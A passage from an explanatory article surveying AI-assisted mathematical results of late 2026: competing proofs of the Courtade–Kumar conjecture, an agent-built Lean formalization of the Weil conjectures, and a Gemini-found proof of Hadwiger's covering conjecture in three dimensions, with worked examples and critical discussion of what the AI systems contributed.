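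Mahdavifar and Beirami extended the question to summaries of k bits. Copying k bits of X gives k · (1 − h(p)) bits of information. Venkat Chandar and Aslan Tchamkerten had already found summaries that give more for k ≥ 11, and Mahdavifar and Beirami found them for every k ≥ 8.

Their example for k = 8 starts from 12 random bits and a list of 256 codewords of length 12. The summary names a codeword as close as possible to X. At high noise, the information is roughly proportional to a sum over the 12 positions. A position where the codeword agrees with X with probability q contributes (2q − 1)². Copying eight bits makes q equal to 1 in eight positions and ½ in the other four, which gives a total of 8. With the codewords, q is 15/16 in eight positions, 14/16 in three and 12/16 in one. The total is

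8 · 0.7656 + 3 · 0.5625 + 0.25 = 8.0625.

Spreading the errors over all the positions is therefore slightly better than giving up four positions. The advantage appears only at high noise, from about p = 0.27, and is at most about 0.003 bits for this code. For k = 7 the same construction gives a total of 6.984, just under the 7 it would have to beat. Mahdavifar and Beirami searched many other codes without finding a better summary, and conjecture that copying is optimal for k from 2 to 7.

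### Computation, checking and the use of AI

The proofs differ most in how much calculation remains after the number of bits n has dropped out.

| Authors | Remaining calculation | Lean check | AI credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | boxes in three unknowns, with tens of thousands of auxiliary records | yes, by the authors | Gemini agents and other models |
| Vu and Tran | 96 inequalities over 24 noise intervals, plus smaller checks | none reported | ChatGPT |
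| Mahdavifar and Beirami | a short list of fixed numerical comparisons | yes, by the authors | unnamed "generative AI systems" |
| Kramer and Saglam | comparisons between fractions | yes, by Mahdavifar and Beirami | GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

Vu and Tran's programs carry out the 96 comparisons with 256-bit interval arithmetic, and a separate audit uses independently derived formulas and 384 bits of precision. There is no Lean check, so a reader has to trust those programs as well as the written argument.

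Chen and colleagues' main text is more than 60 pages long, and the supplement continues past page 100. They prove everything from first principles, including results they could have cited, so the proof is somewhat less difficult than its length suggests. Kramer and Saglam's proof is much shorter, and it is the best one for a reader who wants to know why the conjecture is true, because the bound Q gives information about every function. A certificate with thousands of boxes proves the inequality without providing a comparable explanation.

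AI had a large part in all four. Vu and Tran write that they formulated the approach and used ChatGPT to develop the proofs, write the verification code and revise the text. They also used it to develop the proofs in the stability paper. Mahdavifar and Beirami say that AI generated the one-bit proof, including the detailed derivations, while they gave high-level direction and feedback and did the final review. They describe the extension to several bits as entirely human-directed, though AI helped with proofs and computations. Kramer and Saglam write only that they obtained their proof in "interactive collaboration" with the two models.

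### Whether the proof needed an agent team

Proving the conjecture evidently didn't require an agent team. Kramer and Saglam found a shorter proof by working interactively with two models, and Vu and Tran name only ChatGPT. Mahdavifar and Beirami don't describe their setup, so they may have used agents.

After thirteen years without a proof, several appeared within a week, most likely because of better language models and the recent work by Yu and the Hong Kong team. Google's harness can't explain the timing, because the other groups didn't have it. The discoveries may also have been further apart than the posting dates suggest, since two teams coordinated their posting and anyone else with a nearly finished proof then had good reason to hurry.

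This doesn't show that a chatbot would usually have been enough, because successful attempts get published and nobody knows how many people tried to prove the conjecture with a model and failed. The papers also don't report how long the work took or what it cost, so readers can't tell whether Google's team needed more or less human effort than the others.

The agent team may well have mattered for the route that Chen and colleagues took, which involved many separate regions. But the Hong Kong researchers had chosen that route, and the other proofs suggest it was one of the harder ones. The agents carried out this laborious plan successfully but did not find the short induction that would have made most of the work unnecessary.

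In return, Chen and colleagues get a more general result. Their inequality holds for any assignment of probabilities to the corners of the cube, so it also covers answers that depend partly on extra coin flips. For example, if a randomized answer has 0.531 bits of information about X, their inequality implies that at p = 0.1 it has at most 0.320 bits about Y, exactly as much as a single bit that starts with the same information. Log-Sobolev contraction gives a weaker bound of 0.340 bits. The main theorems of the other three papers concern answers without added randomness, although Kramer and Saglam say that one of OpenAI's two proofs also covers randomized answers. Of the four papers, only Chen and colleagues' proves the Bellman inequality for φ, the main conjecture of the Hong Kong team's 2025 paper.

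## November 2026: the Weil conjectures in Lean

Google's other main mathematical result of November concerned the Weil conjectures, which had already been proved. The conjectures describe how many solutions a system of polynomial equations has in finite number systems of increasing size. André Weil posed them in 1949, and Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest of them in 1974.

These number systems are finite fields. A field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The field of 5 elements consists of the numbers 0 to 4, and calculations in it keep only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 · 4 = 2. For every n there is exactly one field with 5ⁿ elements. The field of 25 elements comes from adding a square root of 2, which the field of 5 elements lacks, much as adding a square root of −1 to the real numbers gives the complex numbers.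 Its elements are the 25 expressions a + b√2 with a and b between 0 and 4. The remainders after division by 25 do not form a field, because among them 5 · 5 = 0, which makes division by 5 impossible.

### One curve over larger and larger fields

The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 defines a curve. Over the field of 5 elements there are only 25 pairs (x, y) to try, and the squares are 0, 1 and 4.

| x | x³ + x + 1 | Possible y | Solutions |
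|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 3 | 2 |

Geometers add one point "at infinity" to these eight, which brings the total to 9. Lean can confirm the eight by trying every pair:

```lean
example : (Finset.univ.filter fun p : ZMod 5 × ZMod 5 =>
    p.2 ^ 2 = p.1 ^ 3 + p.1 + 1).card = 8 := by
  decide +kernel
```

A count over one small field is therefore easy. The conjectures are about infinitely many fields at once. Let N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on be the numbers of points over the fields of 5, 25, 125 and more elements. Weil collected them in one expression, the zeta function of the curve:

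Z(T) = exp(N₁T + N₂T²/2 + N₃T³/3 + …).

For this curve it equals

Z(T) = (1 + 3T + 5T²) / ((1 − T)(1 − 5T)).

The 3 comes from the first count, since 9 is 3 more than 5 + 1, and it determines all the later ones. To see how, write the numerator as (1 − αT)(1 − βT), where α + β = −3 and αβ = 5. Taking logarithms then gives

Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ.

For n = 2, α² + β² = (−3)² − 2 · 5 = −1, so the curve should have 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 points over the field of 25 elements. A direct count gives the same number. Every element of the small field has a square root in the larger one, so the five old values of x give two points each, or 10 in all. Of the 20 new values of x, eight make x³ + x + 1 a square, which adds 16 points, and the point at infinity brings the total to 27.

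All four of Weil's conjectures are visible in the formula:

- Rationality: Z(T) is a quotient of two polynomials, so finitely many counts determine all the others.
- The functional equation: replacing T by 1/(5T) leaves Z(T) unchanged. This symmetry exchanges α with β, and 1 with 5.
- The Betti numbers: the factors 1 − T, 1 + 3T + 5T² and 1 − 5T have degrees 1, 2 and 1. The complex solutions of the same equation, with the point at infinity, form the surface of a doughnut. It has one piece, two independent loops and one closed surface, and topologists call these numbers its Betti numbers.
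- The Riemann hypothesis: α and β are (−3 ± i√11)/2. The square of their size is (9 + 11)/4 = 5, so both have size √5.

The last part has its name because substituting T = 5^(−s) puts all the zeros of Z where s has real part ½, as in the Riemann hypothesis for the ordinary zeta function. This part also implies that the number of points differs from 5ⁿ + 1 by at most 2 · 5^(n/2), since α and β have size √5.

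| Elements in the field | Points on the curve | Difference from 5ⁿ + 1 | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | +3 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 27 | +1 | 10 |
| 125 | 108 | −18 | 22.4 |
| 625 | 675 | +49 | 50 |
| 9,765,625 | 9,768,627 | +3,001 | 6,250 |

Weil's conjectures extend this to smooth projective varieties of any dimension. A variety is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations, "smooth" means it has no corners or crossings, and "projective" means it includes its points at infinity. For a surface over a field of q elements, the zeta function has the form P₁P₃/(P₀P₂P₄), and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. The degree of Pᵢ is the i-th Betti number, and the numbers that correspond to α have size q^(i/2).

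For example, the surface xy = zw has q² + 2q + 1 points in projective space. The coefficients 1, 2 and 1 are its Betti numbers in dimensions 0, 2 and 4, and those in dimensions 1 and 3 are zero. Most surfaces have no such simple formula, but the conjectures still limit how far the count can differ from the main term.

### From Weil to Deligne

In the 1930s, Helmut Hasse proved the bound for curves like the one above, and Weil proved it for all curves in the 1940s. Bernard Dwork proved rationality in every dimension in 1960.

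Weil had also seen why topology should matter. The Frobenius map raises each coordinate to the 5th power, and the only points of the curve it fixes are those with coordinates in the field of 5 elements. Similarly, Nₙ is the number of points fixed by applying the map n times. In topology, a formula due to Solomon Lefschetz counts the fixed points of a map from its effect on the holes of a space. If something similar held here, each hole would contribute an eigenvalue, a factor by which Frobenius stretches it. For the curve, the eigenvalues would be 1 in dimension 0, α and β in dimension 1, and 5 in dimension 2. The alternating sum of their nth powers, 1 − (αⁿ + βⁿ) + 5ⁿ, is the formula for Nₙ.

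Ordinary topology doesn't apply, though, because a finite field has no useful notion of points being close together. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others built a substitute called étale cohomology. It replaces the small neighborhoods of topology with étale maps, which are roughly unbranched coverings of parts of a variety. It gives each variety a list of vector spaces H⁰, H¹, H² and so on, on which Frobenius acts. A fixed-point formula for these spaces proves rationality, a duality between them proves the functional equation, and a comparison with complex varieties gives the Betti numbers. This left only the conjecture about the sizes of Frobenius's eigenvalues to be proved.

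Deligne's additional tools included Lefschetz pencils, a theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis, and a method of Rankin's, according to 新智元's *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026), an article by a Chinese AI news outlet. The article gives the length of the proof as more than 150 pages, but that includes a sequel from 1980. The 1974 paper has 35 pages and relies on a far larger body of work by Grothendieck's school. In outline, it works like this:

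1. Deligne first weakens the goal. For a variety of even dimension d, he aims to show only that each eigenvalue α on the middle space Hᵈ has size at most q^(d/2 + 1/2), which may be too large by a factor of √q. Applied to a product of k copies of the variety, where αᵏ is an eigenvalue, the same bound gives |α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)). Since k can be as large as one likes, |α| ≤ q^(d/2). Duality pairs α with qᵈ/α, which obeys the same bound, so |α| is exactly q^(d/2). An induction on the dimension covers the other spaces.
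2. He slices the variety with a family of hyperplanes, one for each point t of a line. This is a Lefschetz pencil. Each slice has dimension n = d − 1, and all but finitely many slices are smooth. The exceptional ones have a single crossing of the simplest kind.
3. When t goes around an exceptional value, the holes of the slice come back rearranged. By the theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis, these rearrangements are as varied as the geometry allows. Very few quantities survive all of them, and Deligne can list those quantities and say how Frobenius acts on them.
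4. He multiplies together series built from all the slices, using even powers 2k of the eigenvalues. This is Rankin's method. Even powers make every coefficient nonnegative, so the product can't converge at a point where one of its factors diverges. Step 3 shows where the product first diverges, which bounds each factor: |α|^(2k) ≤ q^(kn + 1) for every eigenvalue α in the relevant part of a slice's cohomology. Letting k grow gives |α| ≤ q^(n/2).
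5. The bound for the slices gives the rough bound for the whole variety that step 1 needs.

The nonnegative coefficients matter because eigenvalues can cancel in a sum, so a bound on the sum doesn't by itself bound each eigenvalue. On the example curve, α² and β² both have absolute value 5 but add up to −1.

In November 2026, days after Google's report, GPT-6 Astra found a much shorter way to prevent the cancellation. The idea came from a footnote by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, in notes on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. As 新智元 describes it, the proof counts the solutions of an equation of the form x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … and splits the count into a main term Mᵏ and a remainder. The undergraduate-level Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the remainder. A theorem about slices called weak Lefschetz then shows that the eigenvalues all contribute with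 the same sign, so a bound on their sum also bounds each one. The proof doesn't need pencils, rearrangements or the Rankin method, and its core is under six pages.

However, those six pages assume weak Lefschetz and the basic theory of étale cohomology. Most of the work in a complete formal proof is formalizing that theory, whichever final argument is used.

### What Lean's library lacked

Mathlib was already large before the run. In *Lean*, a talk given in May, de Moura (2026) counted more than 2.2 million lines and 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. He said the library needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics.

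Étale cohomology shows why a count of missing definitions can mislead. Mathlib had schemes (the modern form of varieties), étale maps, the étale topology and a general definition of sheaf cohomology. With these, one can define étale cohomology groups in a few lines. The groups are useful because of theorems showing that they are finite, behave well in families, and satisfy duality and the fixed-point formula. These theorems take hundreds of pages to prove in textbooks, and Mathlib evidently lacked most of them.

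Even far more basic geometry was missing from Lean. In December 2025, *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves*, a paper about an inequality found with AI, noted that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had formalized divisors on algebraic schemes or intersection numbers in Lean. Intersection numbers count how often curves on a surface meet, and Deligne's third step needs a related notion for how the holes of a slice intersect.

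Grothendieck's vanishing theorem illustrates how much work it can take to formalize one basic result. The theorem is that the sheaf cohomology of a suitable n-dimensional space is zero in degrees above n, and its proof takes about three pages in the standard graduate textbook. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, a page on Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists a Lean proof that AI agents wrote in spring 2026. That proof is 5,061 lines long and took 35 days and about $15,000 in model costs. The agents built it on Mathlib but as a separate project.

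On 4 November, the AI company Axiom released a Lean version of the whole Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the length of the Lean version as about 16 million lines. The Stacks Project has long chapters on étale cohomology, so much of the missing theory existed in Lean nine days before Google's report. Google's agents may still have built their own version, since they had probably done most of their work by then.

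### The run by Teamwork-LEAP

Teamwork-LEAP, running on Gemini 4 Argon, needed about 28,800 calls for its 1.8 million lines, by 金融界's count, or about 62 lines of finished code per call. Many calls in LEAP go to informal plans, failed attempts and reviews, which add no code to the final version. If a call means one request to the model, the successful requests must have produced several hundred lines each, which Argon may be able to do. But a call could also mean one use of LEAP as a tool, with many model requests inside it. In that case the project took far more than 28,800 model requests, and the figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 15,314 model calls that built the operating system in May.

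The timing is also known only roughly. WATTBA, relaying Google, dates the work to "recent weeks". It places the release of Argon at the end of October, but Google first presented the model on 1 October and, according to its launch post, opened it to everyone on 13 October. If the run started on 1 October, the agents wrote more than 40,000 lines a day, but Google's researchers could have started earlier with an internal version.

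Neither WATTBA nor 金融界 explains how the agents divided the work or what they started with. The proof divides well, since duality, the fixed-point formula and the theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis could be separate milestones for different agents. But the first two depend on the same definition of étale cohomology, so the agents would have had to agree on it early.

How impressive the run was depends partly on what the team started with. Deligne's paper and several textbooks give the proof in detail, and an agent with a search engine can find them. A person might also have given the team an outline that listed the lemmas in order, as human formalization projects usually do. This would have removed some of the hardest planning. WATTBA states that the system worked entirely by itself, which suggests that nobody helped during the run but doesn't rule out an outline supplied beforehand.

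Somebody also had to write the final theorem's statement in Lean, as human experts had done for one of LEAP's competition tests. If an agent wrote this statement, a mathematician's reading of it was the most important human contribution to the result.

The table compares the size of the code with that of other Lean projects. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" on that proof and went through 29,500 intermediate theorems. The entry on number fields is from 新智元's *仅隔9天，AI再破全实域广义黎曼猜想！00后华人带队再辟菲奖难题新路* (2026), which covers two more results by Axiom.

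| Lean code | Lines | Who wrote it | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, May 2026 | over 2.2 million | over 750 contributors | years of work by volunteers |
| Weil conjectures | about 1.8 million | Google's agents | about 28,800 calls |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Claude | 11 days |
| Stacks Project | about 16 million | Axiom | – |
| Axiom's two results on number fields and modular forms | over 1.3 million | Axiom | – |
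| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 5,061 | three AI systems | 35 days, about $15,000 |

The Weil code is about four fifths the size of Mathlib in May. It is short by the standards of autumn 2026, about a seventh the length of the code for Fermat's Last Theorem. At the vanishing theorem's cost per line, it would have cost about $5 million. Google probably paid much less, because the group behind the vanishing theorem project spent a fifth as much per line on its other project, a theorem from plasma physics, and both projects used models from the spring.

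WATTBA reports the Weil result under a heading that refers to known proofs in the plural, but it names no other old theorem. Other groups produced that autumn's other formalizations of famous theorems. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* acknowledges that two teams independently announced formalizations of that conjecture, and Axiom's website also lists the classification of finite simple groups and the theorem on bounded gaps between primes.

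### Which theorem Lean checked

"The Weil conjectures in Lean" could refer to several theorems that differ greatly in strength. WATTBA and 金融界 give no formal statement, no list of axioms and no link to the code. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Theorem | What the code has to contain |
|---|---|
| The zeta function is rational and symmetric, given any cohomology theory with certain properties | algebra only, with the hard theorems as assumptions |
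| The zeta function of every smooth projective variety is rational, and its eigenvalues have the right sizes | étale cohomology and a proof of the size bound |
| All four conjectures, including the Betti numbers | also a comparison between étale cohomology and the topology of complex varieties |
| Deligne's generalization of 1980 | also a theory for families of varieties, which need not be smooth or projective |

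The theorem in the first row is respectable mathematics, and mathematicians knew how to derive it in the 1960s. Lean would accept it without any unusual axiom, because its assumptions are part of the statement. But the theorem would leave out nearly everything that made the conjectures hard, including the bound Deligne proved.

The length of the code makes this unlikely. Axiom's Stacks Project has about 2,100 lines of Lean per printed page, and at that rate 1.8 million lines correspond to around 850 pages. The standard textbook on étale cohomology and Deligne's proof, by Eberhard Freitag and Reinhardt Kiehl, has a little over 300 pages, but it relies on a good deal of algebraic geometry that Mathlib lacked. The size is about right for a proof from the ground up, whereas the theorem in the first row would take a few dozen pages at most. This is only rough evidence, since the Courtade–Kumar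 code shows that length can depend heavily on the method.

Axioms can hide the same kind of gap. A formal proof could declare the fixed-point formula for étale cohomology as an axiom instead of proving it. The second 新智元 article mentions an interface for external axioms in Axiom's proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis for two large classes of number fields, so large AI-written proofs sometimes take outside results as given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated Lean code needs a few tests for such gaps before anyone relies on it.

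The published accounts don't settle which proof the agents followed either. Deligne's 1974 proof is the obvious candidate, and he is the only mathematician WATTBA names in connection with the proof. Gérard Laumon published a different one in 1987, which replaces the theorem of Kazhdan and Margulis with a version of the Fourier transform. The agents might well have preferred it if they were looking for the easiest route to a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra's short proof came too late for the agents to use, and it would have shortened only the final part of the code, not the much larger part on étale cohomology.

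A reader would not have to understand étale cohomology to know what Google's agents proved. The second theorem in the table is about counting points, so its statement could fit on a single page and needs only varieties, finite fields and polynomials, all of which Mathlib has. The claim about Betti numbers needs more definitions, because Betti numbers refer to the topology of complex varieties, and a reader would have to check those definitions too.

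### A check, and perhaps a library

Hardly anyone doubted the Weil conjectures before the run. Thousands of papers rely on Deligne's bound, and several independent proofs exist. A Lean check makes an error even less likely, but it adds much less certainty than it did for Courtade–Kumar, whose proof was new and had been read by few people.

A check can still find small mistakes that readers miss. A second AI model reviewed the first draft of the short proof from scratch and found that it cited the wrong source for weak Lefschetz. Lean doesn't accept citations, so the agents had to supply a proof of every theorem they used or declare it as an axiom.

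The most valuable lasting part of the 1.8 million lines could be their formal algebraic geometry. Number theorists use étale cohomology constantly, and people who formalize their work will need it in Lean. The best-known example is the Ramanujan conjecture, about a sequence of whole numbers τ(1), τ(2), τ(3) and so on from the theory of modular forms. It states that the absolute value of τ(p) is at most 2 · p^(11/2) for every prime p. When p is 2, τ(p) is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Deligne showed that the conjecture follows from the Weil conjectures. According to 新智元, Axiom announced a Lean proof of a generalization on 30 November and made the code public; the proof also uses the Weil conjectures but takes a different route from Deligne's.

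Such applications need more than the final theorem about counting points. Deligne's derivation of the Ramanujan bound uses the eigenvalues on particular cohomology spaces, so anyone repeating it in Lean would need the definitions inside the code. If Google's agents wrote their own definition of étale cohomology, a theorem about it would not apply to the étale cohomology in Axiom's library until somebody proved that the two definitions agree. That proof is probably not hard, but many other definitions would need one too.

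AI-written code also tends to suit a single purpose. Mathlib has about eight lines per theorem, while the code for Fermat's Last Theorem has about 440 lines per intermediate theorem. The counts may cover different kinds of statement, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference. Mathlib's contributors break proofs into short lemmas in the most general form available, because other people will use them. An agent with one goal can prove a lemma for just the case at hand and prove a similar one again elsewhere.

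*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) is an expert review of a partly autonomous formalization, with Mathlib's conventions as the standard of quality. As the title suggests, code without a `sorry` can still be far from what a library would accept.

Some teams do reuse code from other projects. The Poincaré team adapted parts of several other Lean projects, including one by the group that was formalizing the same theorem. Axiom has linked every declaration in its Stacks library to the passage of the original text it formalizes, so a mathematician can look up a familiar theorem and find its Lean version. In another AI-written library on Reservoir, people set the roadmap and reviewers look for faults in each contribution before it is added.

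Whether others can build on the Weil code depends partly on whether it uses Mathlib's own schemes and sheaves or private copies, and on how general its theorems are. Both could be checked fairly quickly. A proof of duality would be useful in many places if it covered all smooth varieties, but in hardly any if it covered only the slices in a Lefschetz pencil. Someone would also have to maintain the code, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib regularly break older code. By de Moura's count, the organization that develops Lean published 29 releases between August 2023 and May 2026, nearly one a month. At 1.8 million lines, the code is too long to repair by hand. Agents could do the repairs if Google publishes the code and somebody pays for the work.

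## December 2026: the Hadwiger covering conjecture in three dimensions

In early December, news reports on /teamwork also covered a new geometry proof from a related system. 雷峰网 notes that Google does not label the proof a standard /teamwork run. In *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*, Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026) credit "an experimental harness at Google on top of Gemini 4 Carbon". 雷峰网 sees a direct technical link to /teamwork's Long Proof pattern. That is plausible, but the paper mentions neither /teamwork nor the Long Proof pattern, and it doesn't explain how the harness works or how many agents it ran.

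According to *Google Gemini 4助解近70年數學難題 證明8道光可照亮任意三維凸體* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, the paper dates from 24 November. It answers a question the Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger posed in 1957: can eight smaller copies of a convex body always cover it?

### Eight smaller copies

A convex body is a solid shape without dents or holes, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The copies used to cover it must be smaller than the original and may not be rotated, but they can overlap and extend beyond it.

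A cube with sides of length 1 needs all eight. Any two of its corners differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, and a smaller copy is less than 1 wide in every coordinate, so each copy can contain at most one corner. Eight are enough, because copies two-thirds the size cover the cube when one is placed in each corner. The same is true of every parallelepiped (a slanted box), because slanting the cube slants the copies with it.

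Hadwiger's conjecture is that covering a body with smaller copies of itself never takes more copies than it does for a cube. Rounder bodies need fewer copies than the cube. For example, Cook (2026), in *Covering a body with eight smaller copies of itself*, covers a ball with four balls of about 94% of its radius, centered on the corners of a small tetrahedron.

Friedrich Levi proved in 1955 that the corresponding number in the plane is four. In three dimensions, Marek Lassak proved in 1984 that eight copies are enough for any body that is symmetric about a center. For bodies without that symmetry, Ioannis Papadoperakis lowered the upper bound to 16 in 1999, and Andriy Prymak lowered it to 14 in 2023.

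The full conjecture is that 2ᵈ copies are enough in d dimensions, and it remains open in four or more dimensions. The September 2026 paper *Fractional illumination and the optimal exponential rate in Hadwiger's covering conjecture* proves that roughly 2ᵈ · d · log d copies are enough when d is large.

### Lighting the surface

Aiger and colleagues work with an equivalent question, due to Vladimir Boltyanski: how many directions does it take to light every point on the body's surface? A direction lights a point if a ray from that point in that direction enters the interior of the body.

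The connection comes from shifting the body a tiny distance against one of the directions. The interior of the shifted body covers every surface point from which a step of that length in that direction leads inside. If eight directions light the whole surface, the interiors of eight slightly shifted bodies cover the original, so each shifted body can be shrunk a little and together they will still cover it.

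新智元's *Gemini 4 Carbon点亮8颗太阳！70年几何悬案告破，只用6页神级证明* (2026) compares the directions to suns shining on a planet. The picture is helpful but wrong at the corners of a cube, where 新智元 says that one beam can light seven of the eight. A sun can shine on three faces, which have seven corners in total, but its rays enter the cube at only one of those corners and just touch it at the other six. A cube therefore needs eight directions, just as it needs eight copies.

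### Two directions and an outline

When the body is viewed along a direction w, each surface point lies either inside the silhouette or on its outline. If a point lies inside, the line through it parallel to w passes through the body's interior, either in front of the point or behind it, so w or −w lights the point. That leaves six directions to light the outline.

For most directions the outline is a closed curve, such as the equator of a ball. The exceptions are directions parallel to a straight segment in the surface. For example, when you look at a cube along one of its edges, four whole faces lie on the outline. Aiger and colleagues prove that a random direction avoids this problem with probability 1.

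They then measure the curve in units that depend on the body. In each direction, the unit is half the length of the body's longest chord in that direction, so that chord always has length 2. In a cube, for example, every edge and diagonal has length 2.

The key lemma is that a smaller copy of the body can cover any arc shorter than 2. Let K be the body, and take four points x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in order along the arc. Call the lengths of the three steps between them 2a₁, 2a₂ and 2a₃. Each step is a scaled-down version of a longest chord, so there are points pᵢ and qᵢ of K with

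xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = aᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

Now let v = x₁ − a₁p₁ − a₂p₂ − a₃p₃. Adding the steps one at a time gives

```text
x₁ − v = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃
x₂ − v = a₁q₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃
x₃ − v = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃p₃
x₄ − v = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃q₃
```

Every right-hand side is a weighted sum of points of K, with total weight a₁ + a₂ + a₃, which is less than 1 because the arc is shorter than 2. Since K is convex, all four points lie in a copy of K scaled by the total weight and shifted by v.

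Helly's theorem extends this from four points to the whole arc. If every four sets in a family of closed, bounded convex sets in space have a point in common, the theorem guarantees that all of them do. In this case, each point of the arc has its own set, which consists of the shifts that make a smaller copy of K, of fixed size, cover that point. A shift that belongs to all the sets makes the copy cover the whole arc. If the origin is inside K, the direction opposite to that shift also lights the whole arc.

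雷峰网 describes a later version of the paper that does not use Helly's theorem. The theorem is unnecessary because the pattern in the four lines continues for any number of points, so one can take more and more points along the arc and pass to the limit.

An outline shorter than 12 can therefore be cut into six equal arcs, each shorter than 2. Six directions light the arcs, one for each, and w and −w light everything else.

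### Finding a short outline

The remaining task is to find a direction in which the outline is shorter than 12. The table gives the outline lengths for four bodies, leaving out exceptional directions.

| Body | Length of the outline | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Regular tetrahedron | 6 or 8 | 7.30 |
| Regular octahedron | 8 or 12 | 9.40 |
| Cube | 12 | 12 |

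Every edge of these three polyhedra has length 2, so the length is twice the number of edges on the outline. An octahedron's outline has six edges from some directions, which is slightly too long, and four from others. An edge is on the outline when the viewer can see exactly one of the two faces that meet there. From a random direction, the probability of this is the angle between the directions the two faces point in, divided by 180°. That angle is 70.5° for an octahedron, so on average 4.7 of its 12 edges are on the outline.

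The cube's outline has six edges from every non-exceptional direction, so its length is exactly 12 and the method narrowly fails. Aiger and colleagues therefore treat parallelepipeds separately, using the eight copies of two-thirds size. For every other body, they prove in three steps that the average is low enough.

1. They stretch space to make the body as round as possible in a certain sense. Let S be the set of all vectors ½(x − y) with x and y in K. It is symmetric about the origin even if K has no symmetry. After stretching, the largest ellipsoid centered at the origin that fits inside S is a ball of radius 1. Stretching changes neither the number of copies K needs nor the lengths measured with its own ruler. And since the ball fits inside S, no curve is longer by that ruler than by an ordinary one, so a bound on ordinary lengths is enough.
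2. For a polyhedron, a formula of Cauchy's for the perimeter of a shadow leads to an exact result: the ordinary length of the outline, averaged over all directions, is 8 times the average of h(u). Here h(u) is half the width of the body in the direction u.
3. A theorem that Fritz John published in 1948 describes where the largest ellipsoid touches S. It gives contact points v₁, v₂, … and positive weights c₁, c₂, … that add up to 3, with h(u) ≤ c₁|v₁·u| + c₂|v₂·u| + … for every u. Each |vᵢ·u| averages ½ over all directions. So h averages at most 3/2, and the outline averages at most 8 · 3/2 = 12.

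The average of h can equal 3/2 only if the contact points lie on three perpendicular axes and S is a cube, which happens only when K is a parallelepiped. For any other polyhedron, the average outline is shorter than 12, so the outline in at least one direction is too.

A proof for polyhedra doesn't extend to bodies with curved surfaces by approximation, because the smaller copies that cover the polyhedra can approach full size in the limit. Any smooth body needs only four smaller copies, however close it is to a cube, but the cube itself needs eight. As smooth bodies approach the cube, their four copies have to approach full size.

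Aiger and colleagues avoid this problem by enclosing K in tighter and tighter polyhedra, which they use only to measure outlines and never to construct a covering. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about averages, gives a single direction in which infinitely many of the outlines have lengths below some fixed number less than 12. These outlines converge to the outline of K in that direction. Length can drop in the limit but can't increase, so K's outline is also shorter than 12.

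The loss can be large. A ball of radius 1 has an outline of length 2π, or about 6.28, but by the formula in step 2, the outlines of polyhedra that almost coincide with the ball have an average length of about 8, because they zigzag along its equator. The loss does not harm this proof, since it only makes the outline of K shorter.

### Who found the proof

According to the paper, the harness found the proof "with minimal human steering" from Dror Aiger and Goran Žužić, both of Google. A second, agentic harness on the same model wrote the Lean version. Aiger, Žužić and Sariel Har-Peled, of the University of Illinois, then verified the mathematics and prepared the presentation. 自由時報 reports that mathematicians reorganized the core of the proof and simplified it to about six pages of the 20-page paper.

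The AI's share of the work seems larger here than in the Courtade–Kumar proof, where the Hong Kong researchers supplied the overall strategy. Aiger and colleagues don't credit any person with the idea of splitting eight into two and six, or with the choice of ruler. But they don't say what steering they gave. One good hint, such as a suggestion to look at the outline, could count as minimal steering and still have been decisive.

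The proof combines old ideas. Helly's theorem dates from 1923 and John's from 1948, and Günter Ewald, David Larman and Ambrose Rogers studied the directions of segments in the surface of a convex body in 1970. A mathematician could probably have found the proof fifty years ago, but nobody had put these ideas together. A model trained on most of the literature may be well placed to find such combinations.

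### Why the Lean version is short

The Lean version has 13,725 lines in 34 files. Courtade–Kumar took 50 million lines, about 3,600 times as many, and the Weil conjectures took 1.8 million, about 130 times as many.

The constants in the covering proof, such as the average of ½ in step 3, come from a few integrals with exact values, and the rest of the argument applies to all bodies at once. The proof has no numerical certificates like the many in the Courtade–Kumar code.

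The proof also needs far less background theory than a proof of the Weil conjectures. It uses only linear algebra, calculus and basic measure theory, which Mathlib covers well. Aiger and colleagues prove even classical results such as Helly's theorem from scratch, but that takes less than a page.

Their paper is also unusually explicit, which should make it easier to translate into Lean. The Lean version has about 690 lines per page of the paper, a third of the rate for Axiom's version of the Stacks Project. The line count has since changed. 雷峰网 reports 15,025 lines in 29 files for the third version of the paper, or 13,422 without comments.

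The theorem itself takes up very little of this. Written slightly differently from the original, its statement is:

```lean
theorem eight_copies (K : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)))
    (closed_bounded : IsCompact K) (convex : Convex ℝ K)
    (solid : (interior K).Nonempty) :
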